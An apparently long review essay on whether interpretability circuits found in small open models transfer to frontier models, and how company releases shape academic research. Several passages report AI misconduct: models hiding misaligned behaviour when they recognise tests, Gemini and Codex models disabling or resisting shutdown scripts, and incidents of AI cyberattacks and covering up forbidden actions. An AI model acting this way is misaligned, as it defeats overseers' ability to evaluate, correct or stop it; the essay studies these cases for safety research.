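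The team multiplied the output of every head and MLP by the matrix that produces the logits to measure each component's direct contribution to the correct letter. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a prompt with a different correct letter, Chinchilla mostly switched to that letter.

They could also sketch an algorithm in which some heads attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the right answer, and "correct letter" heads use those heads' output to attend to the matching letter and raise its logit. Other heads attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, so they could help only in combination.

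The team had more trouble working out what information the correct letter heads use. They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode "nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should also work when the labels are random letters such as O, E, B and P. On such prompts, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the representation seems to be partly "third item" and partly "the letter C". The team also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects.

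The study by Lieberum and colleagues is good evidence that methods for locating components work on a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, at least for one well-defined task. It is weaker evidence that researchers can then explain what those components compute. The study also left open whether other models use the same algorithm.

### Methods that run and methods that work

It is now fairly easy to run a circuit-finding method on a new model family. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit, reports results from one refined form of attribution patching on six model families, including GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The method needed no family-specific tuning on these models, which ranged from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Runs on 256 examples took 86 to 366 seconds.

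A method can run on a model and still give poor results, as patching every connection individually did on Qwen 2.5 in the MIB benchmark. Compute also limits what researchers can do with larger models. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours. They think detailed circuit discovery may be impractical on frontier models, while methods that need less compute, such as probes, often give only a coarse picture.

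*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* reports an intervention that lost most of its effect on a newer model. The paper uses prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete by recalling "Apple" or copying "Google". It reproduced an earlier study's finding that a few attention heads largely determine the outcome in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. Two heads in GPT-2 small suppress the false answer. When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to that answer by five, true answers rose from 5% to 46% of the total.

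Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B. Copying and recall still competed in it, but the researchers found just one head that strongly favoured copying. Switching it off raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%, and boosting two heads that favoured the true answer worked no better. This function may be spread over more heads in Llama, or the method may have missed the important ones. The researchers could not explain why about half of each answer's final logit appeared in Llama's last layer.

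The intervention also failed on many prompts within GPT-2 small. More than half of the original prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, often products such as the "Nintendo DS Lite" whose names contain the answer. Boosting the two heads made most answers true in only three subject categories. Rewriting the second sentence as a question raised the share of true answers to about 50% without changing the model. When a result does not transfer to a new model, researchers should therefore check how widely it held in the original model.

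### One task, three sets of important heads

Specific circuits vary even among models of similar size. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with two models from another open family, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 separate MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses 8 of them for each token. Only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are therefore active at a time.

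Xu selected heads by where they attend, switched off each type as a group, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu also switched off random heads in the same layers. These are the changes on the indirect-object task, in percentage points:

| Heads switched off | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
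| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

In the name-mover test, the random-head control lowered OLMo's score by about 10 points, so OLMo's name-mover effect is weak, but the other large differences are hard to dismiss. Xu repeated the comparison on the greater-than task, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had both the same most important type of head and a similar effect from it.

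It is less certain whether the models use different algorithms, because accuracy can hide a head's contribution. Switching off the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE barely changed its accuracy but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia, the name movers seemed useless when switched off alone, but switching them off together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model assign the wrong name a higher logit. Backup heads had similarly hidden the importance of the name movers in GPT-2 small. A 2024 study tracing the steps in Pythia found the same basic algorithm in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models may share steps but rely on them to different degrees.

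Xu's set-up may also have affected the results. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on only 57% of Xu's prompts, compared with 99.3% in the original study of the circuit.

The mixture-of-experts model relied heavily on previous-token heads. On three of the four tasks, switching them off did more damage than switching off the heads selected for the task. One of the three was continuing a series, where performance fell by 58 points. Xu proposes that other mixture-of-experts models will show the same pattern, but the evidence comes from one model, and OLMo also depended most on these heads for remembering cities. GPT-2 and Pythia have no experts, so studying them cannot show how a router's choices contribute to an answer.

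Models may form more similar circuits for tasks with few sensible solutions. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, are 52 to 82% structurally similar across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, but cautions that claims of universal circuits would need much broader evidence. Structural overlap is also an unreliable sign of a shared algorithm, as the copying circuits in Pythia showed.

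### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

If circuits in different models correspond at all, researchers might learn the correspondence instead of expecting the same heads to turn up. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They first scored how important each head and MLP is to a task in the smaller model. A learned matrix $W$ then converts those scores, $s$, into a list $m$ with one number for each component of the larger model:

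$$m = \sigma(sW)$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps every entry of $m$ between 0 and 1. If a component's entry is 0.9, its activation becomes 90% of its value on the clean prompt plus 10% of its value on a corrupted one. Training adjusts $W$ to preserve the larger model's normal predictions while keeping the entries of $m$ small on average. For the transfer from the 1-billion-parameter Llama to the 3-billion-parameter one, $W$ maps 528 components to 700, so it contains 369,600 numbers.

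To test whether the mapping $W$ generalised across tasks, the team trained it on five tasks and tested it on a sixth. They measured each circuit by its average faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. From the 1-billion to the 3-billion Llama, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44 over six tasks, compared with 0.38 for circuits found by analysing the larger model directly and 0.25 for random mappings. Scrambling the small model's scores removed most of the advantage, so those scores carried useful information.

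Results for other pairs were weaker. The table shows the best predicted circuits for a multiple-choice task. The last column is a recalculation that subtracts the random score, which Shao and colleagues did not subtract in their own percentages.

| Smaller → larger model | Predicted circuit | Direct analysis | Random mapping | Share of direct analysis's gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 105% |
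| Llama 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 34% |
| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Qwen 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Qwen 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the size gap between models grows. On this task, however, the circuits predicted from the smallest Llama scored about the same for the 3-billion and 8-billion models. Direct analysis did much better on the 8-billion model than on the 3-billion one, which made the prediction look worse by comparison. In the Qwen family, the pair with the widest gap did best, so model family seems to matter at least as much as size on this task.

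Outsiders could not use this method on a closed model, because training $W$ requires the larger model's activations and gradients.

### Similar concepts in different layers

There is better evidence that models agree on what to represent. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two code-writing models of about 7 billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek. It covered 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust.

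For each element, such as a "for" loop, Wilam identified neurons that were active across many varied examples, then removed those that also responded to the same word in a comment or quoted text. If 200 neurons respond to "for" loops and 180 of them also respond to the word elsewhere, the remaining 20, or 10%, are specific to the concept. The elements' rankings by this percentage were similar in the two models, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.

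Qwen and DeepSeek processed the elements in different layers. For both languages, the concept-specific share peaked at around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. A researcher moving from one model to the other would have a fair idea of which concepts to look for but would have to search again for the layer.

The correlations are moderate and depend on the cutoff chosen for counting a neuron as active. They compare how much dedicated circuitry each concept gets, so they do not show that the models represent a "for" loop in the same way. Programming languages are also a favourable case, because their grammar supplies a fixed list of concepts that any competent code model has to handle.

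### Whether newer models are easier to interpret

Researchers have often assumed that circuits get harder to find as models grow. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the type of attention matters more than size. In Pythia, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen 2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be removed to destroy 80% of the performance on each task:

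| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Repeated sequences | over 20 / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Most deployed frontier models use grouped-query attention or something similar, according to Venkatesh, so their circuits might be unusually compact. The experiment cannot establish this because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, the two model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure. A fair test would need matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

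In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both indirect objects and factual recall is in the first layer. Xu found that removing almost any five first-layer heads from OLMo did severe damage, because those heads handle basic processing of the input. Venkatesh's control for the indirect-object task removed a head from a middle layer, so it does not rule out that the Qwen heads matter for the same reason. Head counts are also hard to compare when heads share keys and values. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 12 heads share two sets, so removing one set affects six heads at once.

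The Pythia results raise further doubts. Venkatesh found no working induction heads in Pythia-160M, although the 2024 study had traced them in that model. Venkatesh also measured a logit difference of only 0.41 on indirect objects in Pythia-1.4B, whereas Xu measured 4.00 in Pythia 1B. Venkatesh's prompts may therefore have elicited the behaviour only weakly.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons in early test models looked polysemantic mainly because of ordinary, mostly fixable faults, and that superposition was the wrong explanation. One of those models was InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer contained almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements that became common in later models, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons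 in that layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata describes preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

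The two studies used different measures, so comparing their figures cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the models. Cammarata says the new percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as "one thing". The rating tool also made mistakes. It rated a neuron for the *Titanic* as having unrelated functions because it used only the preceding text, and the next word was often "boat". In small samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons seemed free of arbitrary mixtures when Cammarata considered only strong activations.

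A bigger difficulty is deciding when two functions of a neuron are related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, while someone who had watched it develop would see a sensible extension. If a rater may accept any plausible link between two inputs, a high score is weaker evidence about the network than it appears to be.

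Tests of prediction are therefore more informative than ratings. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran several on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- Given a written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text.
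- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off, in the range where the neuron fires strongly.

These results suggest that neuron-level analysis can work on a modern mixture-of-experts model. The 95% figure is the easiest of them to achieve, since even a rough description of a neuron for Colorado would be enough to separate passages about Colorado from random text. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

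If Cammarata is right, researchers generalized from a few flawed or very small models when they concluded that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. They then spent years and much computing power on dictionaries that newer models may not need. Some independent evidence supports this view, including the compact neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and the MIB benchmark's comparison of neurons with dictionary features. But neurons that look tidy to a human rater do not rule out superposition, since a neuron with one main role can still carry other information weakly. A direct test would apply the same rating method to GPT-2 small, Pythia and Qwen and then check the descriptions by intervening on the neurons.

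### Behaviours that small models do not have

Researchers cannot learn how a frontier model does something by studying a smaller model that cannot do it. This matters most for the behaviours that concern people working on AI safety. Frontier models can reason at length before answering and use software tools to carry out long tasks as agents. Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's activations also suggest that it sometimes registers that it is being tested. GPT-2 small does none of this, so failing to find a "this is a test" feature in it would not show whether Claude has one.

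Long reasoning is also harder to explain with current methods, because most of them explain a single next token. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then gives its answer. Each token comes from a separate forward pass that takes all the earlier text as input. A circuit for the final token might show only that the model copied a conclusion from its own text, although the important step happened 3,000 tokens earlier. In an agent, that step might also depend on a file the agent opened or a search result it received.

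Researchers can deliberately train a model to show a behaviour it lacks. Barez and colleagues cite work that used a model's activations to detect deceptive behaviour trained in this way, which standard behavioural tests missed. Such experiments show whether a detector works on a known case, but a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training could look different inside the model, and the detector might miss it.

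Small models lack some behaviours more because of their age and training than their size. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla could not answer multiple-choice questions by letter, and Lieberum and colleagues suspected that this was because such questions were rare in the training data. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which is 14 times smaller, later got most of the MIB benchmark's easy science questions right, while GPT-2 small got almost none. Researchers with little computing power can therefore study more behaviours by choosing a recent small model.

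### How far shared architecture helps

The best argument that findings from small models hold in frontier systems starts with induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Trott points out that this directly helps predict the next token, which all these models are trained to do. The task is defined by tokens rather than human concepts, so it makes sense in any language model. Induction heads also appear in models of many sizes, so it would be surprising if a frontier transformer had nothing like them.

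Small models can also be useful even when their circuits do not transfer to larger ones. Researchers can use them to test an idea with little compute, see how it fails, and develop a better method for someone with access to a larger model to use. Anthropic's attribution graphs built partly on such work, whether or not Claude shares any circuit with GPT-2 small or Pythia.

But induction heads are an unusually easy case. Copying repeated sequences helps a model predict almost any training text, while the training that shapes how a model refuses requests or acts as an agent differs from company to company. Transformers also differ in architecture. GPT-2 has neither grouped-query attention nor mixture-of-experts layers, and it was never trained as an assistant. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a review, concludes that frontier models need individual analysis because their data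 and designs differ.

Trott mentions the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and train on more data. If it is right, a large open model should be a good guide to a large closed one. It would give little support for generalizing from GPT-2 small, since it predicts less agreement among small models.

On this evidence, small models are suitable for developing methods and studying basic text processing, but they are a poor basis for claims about how frontier models make decisions unless someone repeats the work on a model that shows the behaviour.

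### Tests that include closed models

Outside researchers have almost never tested whether circuit findings transfer to a closed frontier model, because they cannot patch its attention heads or read its features. The nearest substitute is to compare how models respond to changes in the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, made this comparison for eight open models from the Llama and Qwen families and three closed ones: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

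Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The closed models' services return log-probabilities, so the team could compute the difference between the two answers' logits. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much this difference changed. For example, if the difference were 3 with the whole passage and 1 without its second sentence, that sentence would have contributed 2. For each pair of models, the team calculated how much of the variation in one model's results the other's could explain, where 1 means all of it.

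| Compared between models | Typical agreement, open with open | Typical agreement, open with closed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Effect of deleting each sentence | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.90 | Cannot be measured |

Models often gave similar answers while relying on different sentences. An explanation of why an open model answered "yes" may therefore be wrong for a closed model that gave the same answer. Open models predicted closed models about as well as they predicted one another, so being closed did not in itself make a model unusual. Size did matter for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which agreed poorly with all the others.

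The open models attended to much the same sentences, but average attention explained less than 1% of the variation in how much deleting a sentence mattered. This is a reason for caution in research on attention heads, because two models can have heads with matching attention patterns and still use the text differently.

Even this test does not compare circuits, since two models could depend on the same sentence but process it in quite different ways. Chlenski and colleagues also had to leave out Claude and the GPT-5 family because those models' services do not return log-probabilities.

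## How lab releases and priorities influence academic research

Withholding log-probabilities is one of the more visible ways companies limit what academics can study. Several surveys give a rough idea of how much academics depend on company releases, but only one counts interpretability papers separately.

### What academics study, and how they get access to it

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted 66 AI safety papers by who wrote them, what they were about, and how the researchers accessed the model they studied. They collected the papers up to April 2023, starting with those published since 2020 by five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and then adding relevant papers that cited them.

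| Papers | Model built in-house | Company's service | Open model | More than one kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By company researchers | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| By university researchers | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| By both together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| By independent researchers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| On interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| On making models follow users' preferences | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
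| On evaluating models | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| On robustness to attacks and unfamiliar inputs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Company researchers mostly studied their own company's models, while university researchers mostly used open ones. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied only on a company's service. Only one university paper and one independent paper in the whole sample used an in-house model, so at least 12 of the 14 interpretability papers that used one must have had a company researcher as an author.

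The sample probably overstates the companies' share of safety research, because Bucknall and Trager started from the companies' own publications. "Built in-house" also covers toy models, such as a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, so the table does not show that company researchers were studying frontier models.

Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said model access often determined which projects they took on. One described "entire projects" that a university lab had passed over for this reason. Another wanted to study how models handle instructions such as "call the first person x and the second person y". GPT-4 did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled. The interviewee doubted it was worth looking for a mechanism in a model that could hardly do the task.

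The researchers interviewed said, however, that lack of access to large models was not yet holding interpretability back, because its methods were too immature and took too much computing power to use on such models anyway. That view was reasonable in 2023, but it's harder to defend now that Anthropic has traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

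A more recent survey, *Modelpedia* (2026), suggests that open weights affect the kind of evidence researchers can collect. It used a language model to extract 1,026 findings about AI models from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025, and to sort them by type of evidence. A finding is interventional if the researchers changed something in the model and recorded the effect, as in activation patching, and correlational if they only measured and compared. Most findings were correlational. The interventional findings and simple observations of a pattern came mostly from open models.

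This is expected, because researchers usually need a model's weights to intervene on it. But correlational evidence was also common in work on open models, so many researchers who could have intervened did not. The survey covers only one conference, and only the roughly 15% of its papers that an automatic ranking placed highest. A second language model did the checking.

*Modelpedia* lists Llama, GPT and Mistral as the language model families that researchers study most. Mistral's models rarely appear in the best-known work on circuits and dictionaries, where Pythia and Gemma are prominent. Interpretability researchers therefore seem to choose models more for their training checkpoints and ready-made dictionaries than for their general popularity.

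### Why access is only part of the explanation

Scientists who don't study activations also tend to use small, old, open models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson et al., 2025) examined more than 500,000 papers from all fields that cite foundation models (large pretrained models that can be adapted to many tasks). In 2015, the average model that scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average new model. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average adopted model. In every field, the typical adopted model was at least three years old. Since 2019, 78% of adopted models have been open.

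These figures are only a loose guide to interpretability research, since vision models account for 62% of the use. Still, Trišović and colleagues consider cost and technical difficulty a plausible reason for the gap, and both apply to a university group with a few graphics processors. Academics would probably still rely on GPT-2 small and Pythia to some extent even if every company released its best model.

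Researchers who need only a model's text output also use models that lag behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They scored models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and compared each paper's models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5. The papers' lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

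That headline figure relies heavily on estimated dates, because few papers report when the tests took place. Among 746 papers that do, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not test what causes the gap, but they mention publication delays and lack of access as possible causes. One of their examples is a 2026 paper that tests GPT-4o mini, a small closed model, when much stronger ones were commercially available. Withheld weights cannot explain this choice, because the researchers would not have needed weights to test the stronger models either.

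None of these surveys covers papers on circuits or dictionaries separately. A tally of the models used in six tests of dictionary features from 2024 to 2026, all led from outside Google, gives some idea of which models researchers use for such tests.

| Test | Models | Where the dictionaries came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, small Qwen and Llama models | Mostly public sets, including Google's |
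| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Google |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, Llama 3 8B | Trained for the study |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Google, Fudan group |
| Mueller and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Google, Fudan group |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B | Trained for the study |

Five of the six tests used Gemma 2, and four used Google's dictionaries for it. The other two groups had little choice but to train all their own, because one was comparing random seeds and the other needed partly random dictionaries. These are well-known tests picked by hand, so they can't be used to estimate shares for the whole field, but they suggest that researchers use ready-made dictionaries unless those can't answer their question.

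### How a release ends up shaping a study

AxBench, a benchmark from a Stanford-led team, took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels, and Google's release limited its choice of models and layers. The team was testing the released dictionaries, so it made sense to use what was available. But the benchmark has no results for the largest Gemma 2 model because that model's feature labels were not public.

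The choice of model limits which behaviours researchers can study. A group that stays with GPT-2 small to keep its results comparable cannot study behaviours that the model lacks, such as answering science questions. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 without circuit research in mind, but the release still affects which tasks researchers study.

Ready-made dictionaries narrow the choice further. A student in early 2025 might want to know what makes a chat model refuse a harmful request. Google's first set has chat dictionaries for only one model, Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9, 20 and 31. If the important step happens at layer 15, the student can train a new dictionary, adapt one made for the base model, or report what the existing dictionary shows at layer 20. The last option takes an afternoon. If enough students choose it, the literature will contain a lot about layer 20 without anyone having shown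 that refusals depend on it.

Software also affects which methods researchers choose. They can easily patch a newly released model once a library supports it, but they can draw attribution graphs only after somebody has trained transcoders for it. Bucknall and Trager similarly warn that if companies build services for researchers, seemingly minor design decisions could have a large effect on the resulting research.

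Licence terms probably matter less, since none of the licences for Pythia, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 or Llama 3.1 prevents a university group from patching an attention head and publishing the result. Pythia uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Google's terms for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 prohibit certain uses, and anyone who shares a modified version has to pass those prohibitions on. Google can also restrict uses that it believes break the rules. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, anyone who uses the model to build another AI model and distributes it has to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

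Google's terms for Gemma are more of a burden for people who want to release something of their own, such as a version of Gemma deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. Users of Gemma Scope's free dictionaries also have to accept these terms, because the dictionaries are of little use without Gemma 2.

Leading teams also influence which questions seem worth asking. The field's best-known list of open problems, by Sharkey and colleagues, has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also from Harvard, MIT, King's College London and non-profits such as EleutherAI, so the companies did not set that agenda alone.

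The labs' influence on teaching is easier to see. A course run by MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, has a week on interpretability whose learning objectives include attribution graphs, linear probes and natural language autoencoders. Anthropic introduced the first and third in the form that students now learn. Students should also be able to describe a concrete finding about a frontier model, which will nearly always come from a company. The sceptical view that ends the week also comes from the head of a company's interpretability team, Neel Nanda, who argues that interpretability will never reliably catch a deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several.

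### Google DeepMind's pivot

On December 1, 2025, that team announced that it had largely given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed by progress towards this goal, both in their own work and in others'. The team had already lowered the priority of dictionary research after its negative results on detecting harmful requests. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda had also stopped hoping for full reverse-engineering.

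Under the new approach, researchers pick a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a proxy task, a test on today's models that tracks progress on the problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail.

In the post's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Dictionary features did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them.

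Nanda and colleagues hoped others would follow, "both in industry and academia". Some of their advice suits academics well, since simple methods need less computing power. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, without needing to examine its activations. The model's written reasoning showed that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

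Other parts of the advice are hard to follow from outside a company. The post recommends studying models that reason at length and worrying behaviour in models that people use. It leaves out GPT-2 small and other tiny models, arguing that researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. The team still accepts such projects but wants a stronger justification for them. This directly challenges much of the academic work on circuits. The post also attributes part of a five-person Anthropic team's success to being among the first to look inside new frontier models and having private records of those models' training.

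Company researchers face the same barrier when a competitor owns the model. After the Gemini study, another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer instructions. Nanda and colleagues could only guess why, because those models are closed.

Later that December, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2. Callum McDougall, who led the project, also co-wrote the pivot post. Within a month, academics received both advice to try simple methods first and the most complete set of tools yet for the more ambitious kind of work.

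The two can be reconciled. The team still recommends dictionaries for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, and says attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders and can produce the graphs easily. How simple a method is therefore depends partly on what someone else has released. Google had just made attribution graphs, one of the field's most elaborate methods, fairly simple for a student using Gemma 3.

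### Whether academics followed

Some academics had made similar points before DeepMind's team did, and Nanda and colleagues thank Jacob Steinhardt, Stephen Casper and Chris Potts, among others, for doing so. Potts co-wrote AxBench, which appeared at the start of 2025. So at least some of the influence ran from universities to the company, through tests that outsiders had run on the company's own dictionaries.

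Others objected to the pivot. One commenter argued that researchers who have to explain in advance how their work will be useful tend to miss the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin doing this. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, complains that interpretability methods now have to beat simpler methods with less overhead, so the work that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. DeepMind's team would answer that researchers fool themselves without such tests. They point to the months they spent improving how accurately dictionaries rebuild activations, a measure they still cannot translate into practical usefulness.

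*Balancing rigor and utility* raises the narrower problem that a proxy task can stop tracking the real goal without anyone noticing. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write "I should lie now". The pivot post gives this example and tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their proxy tasks, but according to the review, it doesn't say who should do this, when, or how. That criticism seems fair, though researchers who use no proxy task have an even harder time noticing that they are off course.

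These are posts by individuals, so they show that the pivot was controversial but not how many academics rejected it. Research that continued despite the pivot is better evidence. Makou and colleagues, Xu, and Venkatesh published circuit studies in 2026 that used Pythia models. AlgZoo, a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, appeared less than two months after the pivot. But a project can take a year, so some of this work probably began before DeepMind's announcement.

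Nobody seems to have measured whether a substantial number of academics changed course. As a starting point, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked full-time on that agenda in 2025, and the names it lists include university researchers such as David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov. The same review has a separate entry, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), but the boundary between the two is blurry, since Lee Sharkey appears under both. A similar count for 2026 would show whether people had moved, but not whether DeepMind's post was the reason. They might equally have moved because they had read AxBench or noticed that newer models do more interesting things.

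### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Anthropic announced a similar change. Its interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models down into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the previous year the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was also studying how models think at other levels of description.

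One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reached an answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, researchers will have to look at activations to catch problems they could once find by reading the model's reasoning. Another reason is a series of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and organisations and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team now spends considerable effort finding out why these incidents happened.

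This change could leave academics further behind than DeepMind's did. An investigator needs Claude's activations to find out what it was computing during a particular incident, and only Anthropic can record them. Outsiders can study unwritten reasoning in open models, which also solve some problems without writing out the steps, but the ability is probably weaker in those models.

As of December 5, 2026, the announcement is only two days old, too recent to look for an academic response. But the shift Lindsey describes had been under way for a year, and academics had been receiving its products throughout. Outsiders were already using natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens before Anthropic explained its change in priorities, so these tools could have influenced academic work well before the announcement could.

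Researchers also continue the older work on sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson, in the Anthropic Fellows programme, presented a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

The companies also disagree so much about how to study networks that they can hardly be steering academics towards a single programme. DeepMind recommends simple methods and practical tests. Cammarata, at Goodfire, argues for studying the network's own neurons and circuits directly, and is more optimistic than before about understanding a whole network. OpenAI has shown interest in that approach. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

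### Convenience and deliberate steering

Most of the influence described so far works through convenience. A company releases something that would take a university group weeks or months to make, and the group uses it. The company does not need to want any particular result. If convenience drives the choice, researchers should be just as quick to use another organisation's release that saves them the same effort, and some have. After the Fudan group trained dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Kantamneni and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues added that model to their tests.

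Anthropic has no open model, so its releases for outsiders all run on other companies' models, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's lens does on Alibaba's Qwen. Such releases would be an odd way to draw academics towards Anthropic's products. Google does benefit in this way, because every study that uses Gemma Scope also uses Gemma. Someone at Google has probably noticed this, but that is no evidence that it determined what the team released.

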